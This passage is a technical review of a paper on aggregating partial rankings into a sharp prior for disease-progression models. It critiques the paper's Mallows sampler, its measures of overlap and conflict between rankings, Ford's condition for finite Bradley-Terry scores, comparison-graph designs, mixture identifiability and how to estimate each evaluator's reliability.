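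Sharpness varies widely between the models, but separation does not distinguish them. The calibration column gives the range over the five versions that could have generated the true order. The Plackett-Luce energy has the lowest calibration even when a Plackett-Luce model generated the true order (0.66). The Mallows energy has the highest calibration whichever model generated it. Hao and Austerweil expected this, because calibration compares energy with Kendall distance and the Mallows energy is itself a Kendall distance.

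Even so, the Mallows calibration values are surprisingly high. If true orders scatter around the centre with a W of 0.47, each has a Spearman correlation of about √0.47 = 0.69 with the centre. Across random rankings, the distance to the centre and the distance to the truth should then correlate at about 0.7, but the reported value for θ = 1 is 0.95. The paper defines calibration using the "average" distance, so Hao and Austerweil may have averaged over rankings with equal energy, which would remove much of the noise. With 15 items, a Mallows energy has only 106 possible values, so many of the 1,000 rankings would have the same energy, while Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce energies rarely coincide. Averaging would therefore favour the Mallows and pairwise models, which do have the highest calibration.

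### Predicting sharpness from the inputs

Hao and Austerweil then fitted a linear regression for each version to find out how sharpness depends on the partial rankings. The table gives the coefficients. R² is the share of the variation in W that the regression accounts for.

| | Plackett-Luce | Bradley-Terry | Pairwise | Mallows, θ = 1 | Mallows, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.142 | 1.013 | 0.942 | 1.082 | 1.240 |
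| Number of rankings | −0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.113 | −0.121 |
| Average length | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.047 | −0.048 |
| Conflict | −0.257 | −0.030 | −0.116 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| Overlap | −0.567 | −0.073 | −0.095 | 0.283 | 0.292 |
| R² | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Plackett-Luce is the most sensitive to the inputs. If overlap rises by 0.2 and nothing else changes, its predicted W falls by 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the pairwise model and 0.015 for Bradley-Terry. Overlap probably lowers sharpness in the score models because rankings that share items can contradict each other, which brings the fitted scores closer together. Raising conflict by 0.2 lowers the Plackett-Luce W by 0.05 and the Bradley-Terry W by less than 0.01. The Bradley-Terry rankings are nearly identical in this simulation, which leaves little variation for the inputs to explain.

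Hao and Austerweil suggest using the regressions to choose a model. A researcher who wants artificial data with a particular sharpness would calculate the four characteristics of the inputs and pick the version whose predicted sharpness is closest to the target. This should work for inputs like Hao and Austerweil's, except under the pairwise model, where the R² is too low. But even fairly ordinary inputs can give impossible predictions. For two rankings of nine items that share three items, in the same order, the predicted Plackett-Luce W is 1.06, although W cannot exceed 1.

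In the two Mallows columns, unlike the others, conflict between the inputs does not affect sharpness, because θ is fixed and conflicting inputs can move only the centre.

For a given θ, the scatter should depend only on the number of items m, which the regression leaves out. The other three predictors probably stand in for it. More rankings and longer rankings bring in more distinct items, while more overlap means fewer for the same total length. With two rankings, m is twice the average length divided by (1 + overlap). Two rankings of nine items contain 15 distinct items if they share three, and 12 if they share six. The regression for θ = 1 predicts a W of 0.49 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Adding m to the regression would test this explanation, because the other coefficients should then shrink towards zero if it is right.

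True draws from a Mallows model with θ = 1 per reversed pair become more alike as the list grows. Their W is 0.81 for ten items, 0.90 for 15 and 0.93 for 18. This conflicts with the regression, which implies that longer lists are less sharp.

### What the sampler returns

The likely cause is the way Hao and Austerweil generate rankings. For every model except Plackett-Luce, their algorithm starts from a random ordering, accepts or rejects 500 random swaps and, as printed, returns the lowest-energy ordering found instead of the last one. After enough swaps, the last ordering would be approximately a random draw from the model. The lowest-energy ordering comes from a short search for the most probable ranking, so it will usually be much closer to the centre.

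One can check this against the Mallows results, because the W of true draws is easy to calculate. An item's position varies from draw to draw with a variance of about 2φ/(1 − φ)², apart from items near the ends of the list. The positions 1 to m have a variance of (m² − 1)/12, and W is the share of this that comes from differences between the items' average positions. So

W ≈ 1 − [2φ/(1 − φ)²] / [(m² − 1)/12].

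In a Mallows model with 15 items and θ = 1 per reversed pair, φ is 0.368 and Kendall's W is 1 − 1.84/18.67 = 0.90. This is far above the reported 0.47.

Perhaps θ multiplies one of the other distances in use. The paper defines only the normalised one, and with θ = 1 the central ranking would then be only e, or 2.7, times as probable as its exact reverse, so true draws would look almost random. The other candidate is the number of reversed pairs divided by m, a conversion that also appears in the example code in Quantargo's *sample mallows*. The table compares all three with the reported values, for 15 items:

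| | W, θ = 1 | W, θ = 10 | Separation, θ = 1 | Separation, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True draws, number of reversed pairs | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True draws, that number divided by m | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| True draws, normalised distance | below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Lowest energy in 500 steps, normalised distance | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
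| Reported | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No kind of true draw reproduces the reported values. The lowest-energy ranking from a search with normalised distance comes close to all four.

The estimates for the search are rough. With normalised distance and θ = 1, a swap hardly changes the energy, so the algorithm accepts nearly every swap and moves almost at random among the orderings. A random ordering of 15 items reverses an average of 52.5 pairs relative to the centre, with a standard deviation of about 10. The best ordering visited in 500 steps reverses about 25 pairs, and rankings at that distance from the centre have a W of about 0.5. With θ = 10, the walk drifts slightly towards the centre, the best ordering reverses about 18 or 19 pairs, and W is about 0.6.

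A search of this kind would also explain why longer lists are less sharp in the regression. The number of orderings grows very quickly with m, so a search of 500 steps ends farther from the centre. For θ = 1, W falls from about 0.6 for 10 items to about 0.4 for 18.

It would also explain the perfect separation. The best of 500 independent random rankings has lower energy than a new random ranking in 500 cases out of 501. Successive orderings in the search are not independent, since they differ by a single swap, but the proportion should still be above 99%. With normalised distance, the separation would therefore be 1.00 even if the model were nearly flat, so it shows only that the search worked.

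This criticism is based on a reading of the paper and on arithmetic, not on rerunning the experiment. The change log for the released software, PyPI's *pyjpm* (2025), is consistent with the criticism but does not confirm it. A July 2025 entry gives the running time as the number of steps multiplied by the number of rankings, which suggests a separate search for each ranking, but no entry specifies which ordering the function returns. Comparing the last ordering with the lowest-energy one in a few runs would answer the question.

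If this reading is right, the values for Bradley-Terry, pairwise preference and Mallows depend on the number of steps, and a long enough search would give the Mallows model a W of 1 for any positive θ. The paper's algorithm for Plackett-Luce instead draws rankings directly from the model. The gap between 0.96 for Bradley-Terry and 0.74 for Plackett-Luce would then reflect both the models and the two ways of generating rankings. Direct draws from Bradley-Terry would probably still be sharper, since the same scores give a much wider range of energies in the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, but the simulation cannot show by how much. According to an August 2025 entry in the PyPI change log, the swapping algorithm was added to Plackett-Luce as well, so the published Plackett-Luce figure may not come from direct draws.

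The Mallows model permits direct sampling when it uses Kendall distance, although Hao and Austerweil write that the model does not permit it. The insertion method of Doignon and colleagues would have let them sample directly from two of the five versions.

### Does a sharp prior improve accuracy?

Hao and Austerweil mainly wanted to find out whether single-disease orders help to recover the joint order from patient data, so they also simulated patients for every true order.

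They compared their method with an event-based model, which infers the order of biomarkers from a single set of measurements per patient. A biomarker that is abnormal in nearly all patients probably changes early, and one that is abnormal only in the sickest patients probably changes late. They used the version from *Stage-Aware Event-Based Modeling (SA-EBM) for Disease Progression* (Hao, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2025). It re-estimates the distributions of healthy and abnormal values as it runs, and also models how many patients are at each stage of the disease.

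The combined method first applies the event-based model to each single disease, using datasets four times as large as the joint one. The resulting orders are the partial rankings. A ranking model turns them into an energy, and a search of 20,000 steps looks for the joint order with the highest value of

log P(patient data given σ) − E(σ).

The energy therefore acts as a prior, which sets how plausible each order is before the analyst sees data from patients who have both diseases. The wider the range of energies, the more patient data it takes to outweigh the prior.

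The table shows the normalised Kendall distance between the estimated order and the true one, so lower values are better. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.01.

| Model that generated the truth | No prior | Pairwise prior | Bradley-Terry prior | Plackett-Luce prior | Mallows prior, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | no improvement |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
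| Mallows, θ = 1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With 15 items there are 105 pairs, so an error of 0.19 means that about 20 pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.15 means about 16. When a Plackett-Luce model generated the truth, the matching prior reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.17. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 participants, where the patient data contain the least information.

The improvement of roughly 21% reported in the abstract is the fall from 0.19 to 0.15, which occurred when the truth came from one of the two sharpest models. On the Plackett-Luce data the improvement was 15%, and on the Mallows data there was none. Estimates of how far each patient's disease had progressed also improved only slightly. On the pairwise data, their average error fell from 0.79 to 0.75 stages, with confidence intervals of ±0.07.

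The Bradley-Terry prior did the most harm on the Mallows data, where it raised the error from 0.19 to 0.23, or about four more pairs in the wrong order. The Mallows model takes its centre from a Bradley-Terry fit, so the prior and the truth had the same centre, apart from errors in the estimated single-disease orders. But the prior was too sharp. It gave almost no probability to orders as far from the centre as the true ones, so it pulled the estimate away from what the patient data showed.

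Hao and Austerweil conclude that the prior should match the process that generated the truth, and that an analyst should estimate the sharpness of that process and choose a model with similar sharpness. The results for the pairwise and score models support the first recommendation. The second is hard to apply outside a simulation. Hao and Austerweil assume that all patients with a given combination of diseases share one joint order, and nobody can measure from a single order how much it would vary. Their regressions predict the sharpness of each model from the inputs, but they don't show how sharp the real process is.

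The Mallows results are weaker evidence for matching, because the Mallows prior did no better than having no prior even when a Mallows model had generated the truth. If the distance is normalised, the energy of the worst possible order at θ = 1 is only 1 higher than that of the best. Data from 50 to 200 participants would easily outweigh such a small difference, so the prior would be harmless because it had almost no influence. However, the change log on PyPI mentions trials with a scaling factor for the energy, so the prior may have had a different weight in the final experiments.

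### The test on real patients

The real data came from the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center. Hao and Austerweil estimated one order from 59 patients with Alzheimer's disease and another from 525 patients with vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply. They then estimated the joint order for 37 patients with both conditions, together with 188 healthy participants. The Alzheimer's order contained 14 biomarkers and the vascular order contained six. Five were in both, so the joint order had 15.

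The true order is unknown for real patients, so they compared the results with published research on how the two diseases interact. They looked especially at white matter damage, the only biomarker unique to the vascular order. The event-based models without a prior and with a Mallows prior both placed this damage after the first molecular changes and around the start of cognitive symptoms, but before widespread brain shrinkage. This placement fits the view that vascular disease speeds up damage that Alzheimer's has already begun. They judged the Mallows result "a little better" because it agreed more closely with evidence that amyloid and tau change years before other signs appear.

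This is a matter of judgement, and the paper does not report a numerical measure of agreement with the literature. Expectations about the right answer also influenced one of the inputs. The vascular dataset was too large to run the model many times, so the researchers ran it twice and kept the order that seemed more plausible.

The results were good both with the Mallows prior and with no prior, so they infer that the real process might not be very sharp. That is possible, but a nearly flat prior would give much the same order as using no prior, regardless of the real process. A Mallows prior with a larger θ would be a better test because it would have enough weight to change the result.

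## Overlap between the input rankings

If S_k is the set of items that evaluator k ranks, then

overlap = (number of items that belong to at least two of the sets S_1 to S_K) / m.

Suppose one person reports ABC and another reports CDE. Only one of the five items, C, appears in both lists, so the overlap is 1/5. The only full order that fits both reports is ABCDE, because C is last in the first list and first in the second. If the second person reports DEF instead, the overlap is 0 and 20 orders fit, one for each way of choosing which three of the six positions go to A, B and C.

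The number of orders that fit also depends on the shared item's position in each list. ABC and ADE have an overlap of 1/5 too, but six orders fit them, because A comes first and the lists do not determine how to combine BC with DE. A high overlap does not guarantee that few orders fit. If two people report ABC and two others report DEF, every item appears twice and the overlap is 1, yet the same 20 orders fit as before.

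### Ford's condition

The Bradley-Terry model has finite best-fitting scores only if the reports meet a condition that the mathematician Lester Ford gave in 1957. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that someone ranked above an item in the other. Hunter restates this condition using arrows. If an arrow runs from each item to every item that someone ranked below it, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) gives the same condition for the Plackett-Luce model when the rankings contain no ties.

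The condition can fail in two ways. If one group wins every comparison with the other, doubling the weights of all its items raises the likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood scores of the two groups are infinitely far apart. If no ranking compares items from the two groups, doubling one group's weights does not change the likelihood, so the data do not determine the distance between the groups.

ABC and CDE fail in the first way, because nobody ranked anything above A. Suppose the five scores fall in equal steps of δ. The Bradley-Terry likelihood of the six comparisons is 0.22 at δ = 1 and 0.97 at δ = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as δ grows. At δ = 5, the odds that A ranks above E are about 485 million to one, although nobody compared A with E. Those odds depend on one person ranking A above C and another ranking C above E.

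If the input rankings are ABC and DEF, maximizing the likelihood pushes the scores within each list infinitely far apart. How the scores in one list compare with those in the other is also undetermined, because adding any constant to the scores of D, E and F leaves the likelihood unchanged.

Finite scores require rankings that contradict each other, however much the rankings overlap. If some full order fits all the rankings, its first item never loses, so Ford's condition fails. For example, if a hundred people all report ABC, the overlap is 1 but there are no finite scores. Overlap matters because it makes contradictions possible. Two rankings can contradict each other only if they share at least two items, but three can do so when each pair of rankings shares only one, as with AB, BC and CA.

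A single comparison can therefore have an enormous effect. Turner and colleagues describe two pairs of items, where A and B are equally good and so are C and D, but nobody has compared an item from one pair with an item from the other. If one person then ranks A above C, the fit puts C and D infinitely far below both A and B. Suppose that A and B had each won one of their two comparisons, as had C and D, and that somebody else now ranks D above B. All the scores become finite, and A and D have only twice the weight of B and C.

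Whelan describes a method for finding which pairs of items have a weight ratio that is zero, infinite or undetermined, so that an analyst can report only the other pairs. Turner and colleagues' PlackettLuce software stops with an error if the user asks for plain maximum likelihood and the condition fails. A general-purpose optimiser may give no warning. It stops when the likelihood has almost stopped rising and returns its current scores, which depend on its starting point and stopping rule.

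### Why low overlap may have made the simulation sharper

This may explain why the score models in the biomarker simulation were sharper when overlap was low. Hao and Austerweil give formulas for fitting both models by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on large scores. Their inputs must often have violated Ford's condition, which fails whenever the first or last item in a ranking appears in no other ranking, because nothing is ever ranked above that first item or below that last one. For two random rankings of nine items each, drawn from 18, both rankings contain all four first and last items only about 7% of the time, so Ford's condition fails for at least 93% of such inputs. With four rankings of nine items, it still fails more than half the time.

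As the input rankings overlap less, they contradict each other less often. More scores can then keep moving apart until the optimiser stops, and draws from the model become nearly identical.

Two lists with no items in common can still seem to give a sharp aggregate. If the lists are ABC and DEF and the optimiser starts from equal scores, symmetry keeps A level with D, B with E and C with F, while the three levels move further apart. Kendall's W for the draws approaches 0.91, because only the order within each level varies. If the draws were spread evenly over all 20 orders consistent with both lists, W would be 0.70. For two lists of nine items each, the corresponding values are 0.99 and 0.89.

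This explanation is a hypothesis, and there is at least one other. Lower overlap also means more distinct items, and W tends to rise with the length of the list when neighbouring scores stay equally far apart. The regression does not include the number of distinct items, so it cannot separate the two effects. Checking which of the 4,050 inputs meet Ford's condition would help. If runaway scores are the cause, overlap should have a much smaller effect among the inputs that meet the condition, and its effect should also shrink if the models are refitted with a penalty.

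### Penalties and imaginary comparisons

The usual way to keep scores finite is to subtract a penalty such as (c/2) Σ s_i² from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to giving each score a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/c. A larger c pulls the scores closer together.

PlackettLuce instead uses its imaginary item and by default gives each real item half a win and half a loss against it. Every real item is then both above and below the imaginary item, so there is a path between any two items and Ford's condition holds. Turner and colleagues add these half-wins and half-losses even when the condition already holds, because they usually reduce both the bias and the variance of the estimates.

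The additions matter most when data are scarce. In one example, five comparisons link A, B, C and D, and D's only comparison is a loss to A. Without D, the plain fit puts B's score 0.84 above A's. With D and the imaginary item, the difference falls to 0.52, and D gets a finite score 1.15 below A's. The 2002 NASCAR results have a similar problem, because four drivers finished last in every race they entered. Hunter left them out, but the imaginary item lets an analyst keep them.

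For ABC and DEF, the sharpness of the aggregate depends almost entirely on the method and its strength. The table shows Plackett-Luce fits to these two reports, with W for a large number of draws.

| What the analyst adds | Chance of A above B | Chance of A above D | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with c = 1 | 61% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Imaginary item, default setting | 77% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Penalty with c = 0.1 | 85% | 50% | 0.61 |
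| Penalty with c = 0.01 | 97% | 50% | 0.85 |

The reports are the same in every row, so the differences in W come entirely from the analyst's choice. With a very weak penalty, a program that stops early may also return scores that depend on where it stopped. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) show in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* that fitting can become arbitrarily slow as the prior becomes less informative.

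Every fit in the table ties A with D, B with E and C with F. These ties come from the model's assumption that all items are equally good until somebody ranks them, not from any evaluator. That assumption makes the two groups equally good on average. The model also gives A the same chance of ranking above E as above B, although one person compared A with B and nobody compared A with E. If D, E and F came from a batch of much worse answers, the fit would not show it.

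The length of the lists also affects the interleaving. If the reports are ABC and DE, a penalty with c = 0.1 gives A a score of about 1.7 and D about 1.1, because A beat two items and D beat only one. The fitted order is ADBEC, which is a sensible guess if someone assigned the items to the lists at random. An analyst with no reason to believe this might prefer to leave pairs from different lists unordered.

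### How much overlap is enough

A comparison graph has a point for each item and a line between two items if someone ranked both. The lines have no direction, unlike the arrows in Ford's condition, so the graph shows which pairs the rankings could disagree on but not whether they do. The graph determines how accurately an analyst can estimate the scores.

In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) give each line in the graph a weight. An evaluator who ranks k items adds 1/(k − 1) to the line between each pair of them, so the weights of the lines at an item add up to the number of evaluators who ranked it. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix with these totals on the diagonal and minus the weight of each line in the other cells. Its eigenvalues in increasing order are λ₁ = 0, λ₂, …, λ_m.

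Under the Plackett-Luce model, no unbiased estimator can guarantee a total squared error in the scores below a constant times

1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃ + … + 1/λ_m.

The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. For the rankings ABC and DEF, λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite. For ABC and CDE, λ₂ is 0.5 and the graph is connected, but plain maximum likelihood still has no finite solution. Hajek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the true scores lie within a fixed range and restricting the estimates to that range.

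The overlap formula captures little about the graph of comparisons, as a chain and a star of 20 items show. In the chain, evaluators compare each item only with the next. In the star, they compare one common item with each of the other 19. Both designs use 19 different pairs, and in this example evaluators compare each pair equally often.

| 20 items | Overlap if each pair appears once | Most links between two items | Sum of 1/λ |
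|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.90 | 19 | 66.5 |
| Star | 0.05 | 2 | 18.1 |

The chain has 18 times the overlap of the star, but its error bound is 3.7 times as large. An analyst comparing the two ends of the chain has to add up 19 estimated differences, each with its own error, whereas any two items in the star are at most two links apart. With 100 items, the chain's error bound is 17 times the star's.

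Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) study many such designs for the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. With n comparisons of m items, the smallest possible worst-case squared error is proportional to m²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often achieves this rate, and so does the star. Chains, closed loops and barbells have errors of at least order m³/n. In a barbell, evaluators compare every pair within each half of the items but only one pair across the halves, so an error in that linking pair moves a whole half up or down.

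An expander also achieves the best rate. In this kind of graph, each item has only a few lines, but many lines connect every large group to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend it when comparisons are scarce, since comparing every pair of 100 items just once takes 4,950 comparisons.

Asking people to choose the best of several items instead of the better of two changes the error bounds only by a constant factor if few items are shown. Longer rankings are still useful because each one provides several choices.

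Hajek and colleagues prove that assigning items to evaluators at random is close to the best possible design. If each of K evaluators ranks k of the m items, the total number of assignments, Kk, must grow at least in proportion to m for reliable estimates, and growth in proportion to m log m is enough with random lists. The logarithm arises because after m log m random assignments, about one item on average is still in nobody's list. For 1,000 items, m log m is about 6,900 assignments, or 690 people ranking ten items each, although the theorem's bound is this number times a constant that may be large.

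### Getting every pair in the right order

Estimating the scores with a small average error is easier than finding the exact order. In the selective Mallows model, neighbouring items in the centre are equally hard to tell apart however long the list is, and one wrong pair is enough to make the estimated centre wrong. Fotakis and colleagues therefore ask how often each pair must appear. If every pair is in at least a share p of the rankings, the number of rankings sufficient to recover the whole centre with probability 1 − ε is proportional to

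log(m/ε) / [p(1 − φ)²].

Their method ranks each item by how many others beat it in a majority of direct comparisons. At φ = 1/2, each comparison is right at least two times in three. If a pair appears N times, the probability that the majority gets it wrong is at most e^(−N/18). The number of appearances needed per pair grows slowly with the number of items. For a 95% chance that all pairs are right, about 103 appearances of each pair are enough with 6 items, and about 207 with 100 items.

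A random list of ten items out of 100 has a 0.9% chance of containing any given pair, so 207 appearances per pair would take about 23,000 lists. This is a cautious upper estimate, but Fotakis and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the logarithmic growth in comparisons per pair. Longer lists reduce the number of evaluators needed because each list contains more pairs, but each pair still needs the same order of magnitude of comparisons.

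ABC and CDE do not meet the condition, because A and D never appear together. Unlike the majority method, a score model uses the fact that both people compared their items with C, so it can work with far fewer of the possible pairs if its assumption of a common scale is right.

### Why items are missing

The guarantees for random lists fail if the evaluators choose their own items. Hajek and colleagues mention the Netflix challenge data, in which 480,189 users rated an average of 209 films each out of 17,770. That is about 100 million ratings, while m log m is about 174,000 for m = 17,770. But people tend to watch films they expect to like, so a film's absence from a list may be evidence about its quality.

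Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues study a kind of selection they call rank-dependent coarsening, in which a process removes certain positions from each evaluator's full ranking, regardless of which items occupy them. A top-two report, for example, removes every position after the second. Handing out items at random instead selects items regardless of their positions.

The aggregate can be too sharp or not sharp enough, depending on which positions remain in the input rankings. The table extends the Plackett-Luce example with weights 14:5:1, in which the analyst treats whichever two items remain as an ordinary pair.

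| | True chance | First and second positions remain | First and last positions remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 74% | 71% | 88% |
| A above C | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| B above C | 83% | 56% | 86% |

Items look too similar if the reports keep only the top two positions, and too different if they keep only the first and last. In both cases, collecting more reports makes the percentages more precise but does not correct the error.

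However, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that under the Plackett-Luce model, the better item of any observed pair wins more than half the time, whichever positions remain. Given enough data, an analyst can therefore recover the order while ignoring this kind of selection, for example by ranking the items by how many others they beat in a majority of comparisons. The analyst still needs to account for the selection to work out how sharp the aggregate should be.

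The result depends on the model. If 80% of evaluators rank the items ABC, 10% rank them BCA and 10% rank them CBA, and only the last two positions in each ranking remain, the reports become BC, CA and BA respectively. Although 80% of evaluators rank A first, it loses every comparison in which it appears, because the process removes it whenever it comes first.

If the process instead picks two positions at random, there is no bias, since this amounts to picking two items at random. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues tested the difference on 5,000 people's full rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They kept one pair from each person, either always from the same two positions or from two random ones. With the same number of comparisons, the random pairs gave aggregates closer to those from the complete data.

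Selection that depends on the items themselves is worse. If evaluators rank A only when they dislike it, A will seem to be the worst item even if most of them like it. The analyst can't tell this apart from a bad item using the rankings alone, and so has to find out how the evaluators came to rank the items they did.

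## Conflict between the input rankings

With d as the normalised Kendall distance on the items that two evaluators share, the formula for conflict is

conflict = 2 / [K(K − 1)] × Σ d(σ_j, σ_k), with the sum running over all pairs of evaluators j < k.

Ruth's ABCD and Sam's CAB reverse two of the three pairs they share, so their conflict is 0.67. Adding Vera's DEF lowers it to 0.22 under the algorithm that Hao and Austerweil print. Vera shares one item with Ruth and none with Sam, so she has no pair in common with either of them, and the algorithm then returns a distance of 0, the same as for perfect agreement. The three reports AB, BC and CA have a conflict of 0 for the same reason, although no ordering fits all three.

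This probably had little effect on the biomarker simulation. If all permitted lengths are equally likely, only about 3% of pairs of rankings share fewer than two biomarkers. But human evaluators often see only a small part of a long list. If each evaluator ranks a random 10 items out of 100, 74% of pairs share fewer than two items. If everyone ordered their items at random, the formula would give a conflict of 0.13 instead of 0.5. A simple fix is to average only over pairs of evaluators who share at least two items, and to report how many such pairs there are. For Ruth, Sam and Vera this gives 0.67, from one pair out of three.

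The highest possible conflict also depends on the number of evaluators. Two evaluators can disagree on the order of every pair of items, for a conflict of 1. Among three complete rankings, at least two must agree on the order of any pair, so conflict cannot exceed 2/3. In a large group the limit is about 1/2, which can result from either random orderings or two equal camps with opposite orders.

### Three rankings in a cycle

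The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reach the limit of 2/3. Two of the three evaluators put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each item comes first once, second once and last once, so the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models give all three the same score. Every ordering is then equally probable, and W is 0.

Under the Mallows model, the three reported rankings tie as the best centre, each at an average distance of 4/3 from the reports. Random orderings would average 3/2, only slightly more, so the fitted φ is about 0.83. Rankings drawn from the model around any one of the three centres have a W of 0.015.

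The table compares these values with those for three evaluators who all report ABC.

| Model | W if all report ABC | W for ABC, BCA and CAB |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce, fitted | approaches 1 | 0 |
| Mallows, fitted | 1 | 0.015 |
| Pairwise preference | 0.995 | 0 |
| Mallows, θ = 1 by hand | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mallows, θ = 10 by hand | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Although W is 0, 88% of draws from the pairwise preference model are one of the three reported rankings, so this model, unlike the score models, preserves the cycle.

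When θ is set by hand, the conflict does not affect W. The centre is also arbitrary if it comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, as in the biomarker simulation, because all the scores are equal here. The software must break the ties somehow, perhaps alphabetically or by rounding error, and with θ = 10 the model would return that arbitrary order in almost every draw.

### Noise, opposed groups and unreliable evaluators

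Evaluators may conflict because everyone makes mistakes, because groups of them want different things, or because some of them know or care less than others. Suppose a large number of people rank A, B and C in one of these situations:

- Noise: everyone's errors follow the same Mallows model, with centre ABC and φ = 0.40.
- Opposed groups: three quarters prefer ABC, one quarter prefer CBA, and nobody makes mistakes.
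- Unreliable evaluators: half know that the order is ABC, and the other half answer at random.

| Ranking | Noise | Opposed groups | Unreliable evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 45.6% | 75% | 58.3% |
| ACB | 18.3% | 0 | 8.3% |
| BAC | 18.3% | 0 | 8.3% |
| BCA | 7.4% | 0 | 8.3% |
| CAB | 7.4% | 0 | 8.3% |
| CBA | 3.0% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Conflict | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In each situation the rankings reverse an average of 0.75 pairs relative to ABC, so fitting one Mallows model gives the same result every time, with centre ABC, φ = 0.40 and a W of 0.29. The Bradley-Terry fits for opposed groups and unreliable evaluators are also identical, because in both cases 75% of people put A above B, 75% put B above C and 75% put A above C.

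The analyst should respond differently to each cause of conflict. If the conflict is noise, adding evaluators will confirm ABC. If half the evaluators are guessing, it would help to identify the half who aren't. If there are opposed groups, ABC is the exact reverse of the ranking that a quarter of the people want.

Complete rankings show some of the difference, since CBA makes up 3%, 25% or 8% of them. But if each person compares just one randomly chosen pair, opposed groups and unreliable evaluators produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart. Even complete rankings leave some doubt when each person supplies only one, because a population in which everybody reports ABC with probability 75% and CBA otherwise would produce the same data as the opposed groups. The analyst would have to ask the same people again to rule that out.

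### Mixtures of several models

The usual model for groups is a mixture. Each evaluator belongs to group g with probability α_g, and each group has its own ranking model P_g, so

P(σ) = Σ α_g P_g(σ), with the sum running over groups.

With two Plackett-Luce groups, for example, the analyst estimates two sets of weights and the share of evaluators in each group. The analyst can do this only if the mixture is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always give different probabilities for the reports, unless the parameters differ only in how the groups are labeled.

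Zhao and Xia prove that short rankings often fail this condition. Suppose that some evaluators rank their top a items and others rank subsets of b items, with b = 1 if nobody ranks a subset. A mixture of G Plackett-Luce models is then not identifiable if a + b ≤ 2G − 1. This limit is 3 for two groups and 5 for three. A mixture of two groups is therefore not identifiable from top-two lists alone, where a + b = 3, or from complete rankings of three items, which contain the same information.

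They also prove that two groups are identifiable from top-three lists, from top-two lists together with pairs, from rankings of four items, or from single choices out of sets of two, three and four. An analyst who suspects two groups should therefore plan to collect one of these kinds of report. Identifiability does not determine how many reports are enough, though, and two groups with similar tastes can still be hard to separate.

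Mallows mixtures have a similar problem. According to Collas and Irurozki, the first method with guarantees for two Mallows groups works less well as the centres get closer together, and it identified only 10% of mixtures correctly when the centres were the same. Their own method for separating experts from non-experts handles that case. If r is the share of experts, D is the experts' average distance from the centre and the non-experts are c times as far away, the method succeeds with probability 1 − ε when the number of rankings exceeds

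[m(m − 1) / ((c − 2) r D)]² × log(2/ε) / 2.

Suppose half the evaluators are experts who reverse 5 of the 45 pairs among ten items, and the rest answer at random. About 380 complete rankings are then enough for a 95% chance of success. If the non-experts are instead only a little more than twice as far from the central ranking as the experts, the required number becomes enormous.

### Estimating each evaluator's reliability

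An analyst can also give each evaluator their own reliability instead of sorting people into two groups. The Partition-Mallows model of Zhu and colleagues divides the items into relevant and background ones, and only the order of the relevant items matters. Each evaluator first orders the relevant items according to a Mallows model, then inserts each background item among them. Position t = 1 is below all the relevant items, t = 2 is just above the last of them, and so on. Evaluator k places a background item in position t with probability proportional to t^(−γ_k), where γ_k measures the evaluator's reliability.

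With three relevant items and γ_k = 2, a background item ranks below all three 70% of the time and above all three 4% of the time. With γ_k = 0, each of the four places has a 25% probability, so the evaluator cannot tell relevant items from background ones. The method estimates every γ_k, the set of relevant items and their order from the rankings alone. Because it concentrates on the relevant items, it is also less sensitive to careless ordering near the bottom of long lists.

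The weakness of such methods is that they measure reliability by agreement with the other evaluators. If a quarter of the evaluators sincerely prefer CBA, a model with one central order will tend to treat them as unreliable and give them less influence. If only Ruth and Sam have ranked A, B and C, we cannot tell from their rankings which of them is more reliable.

In *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019), Pan, Chen and colleagues also object that a model with a separate reliability for each person will overfit in many applications, because each person supplies only one short ranking and the model has about as many parameters as reports.

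### Asking evaluators to predict one another

Additional questions, such as how others will answer, can help identify the experts. Suppose 65% of people say that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil and expect 90% of others to agree. The remaining 35% know that it is not, but expect 80% of others to get it wrong. On average, people predict that 13.5% will say no, while 35% actually do. Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that exceeds its predicted share, therefore gives the right result even though most people are wrong.

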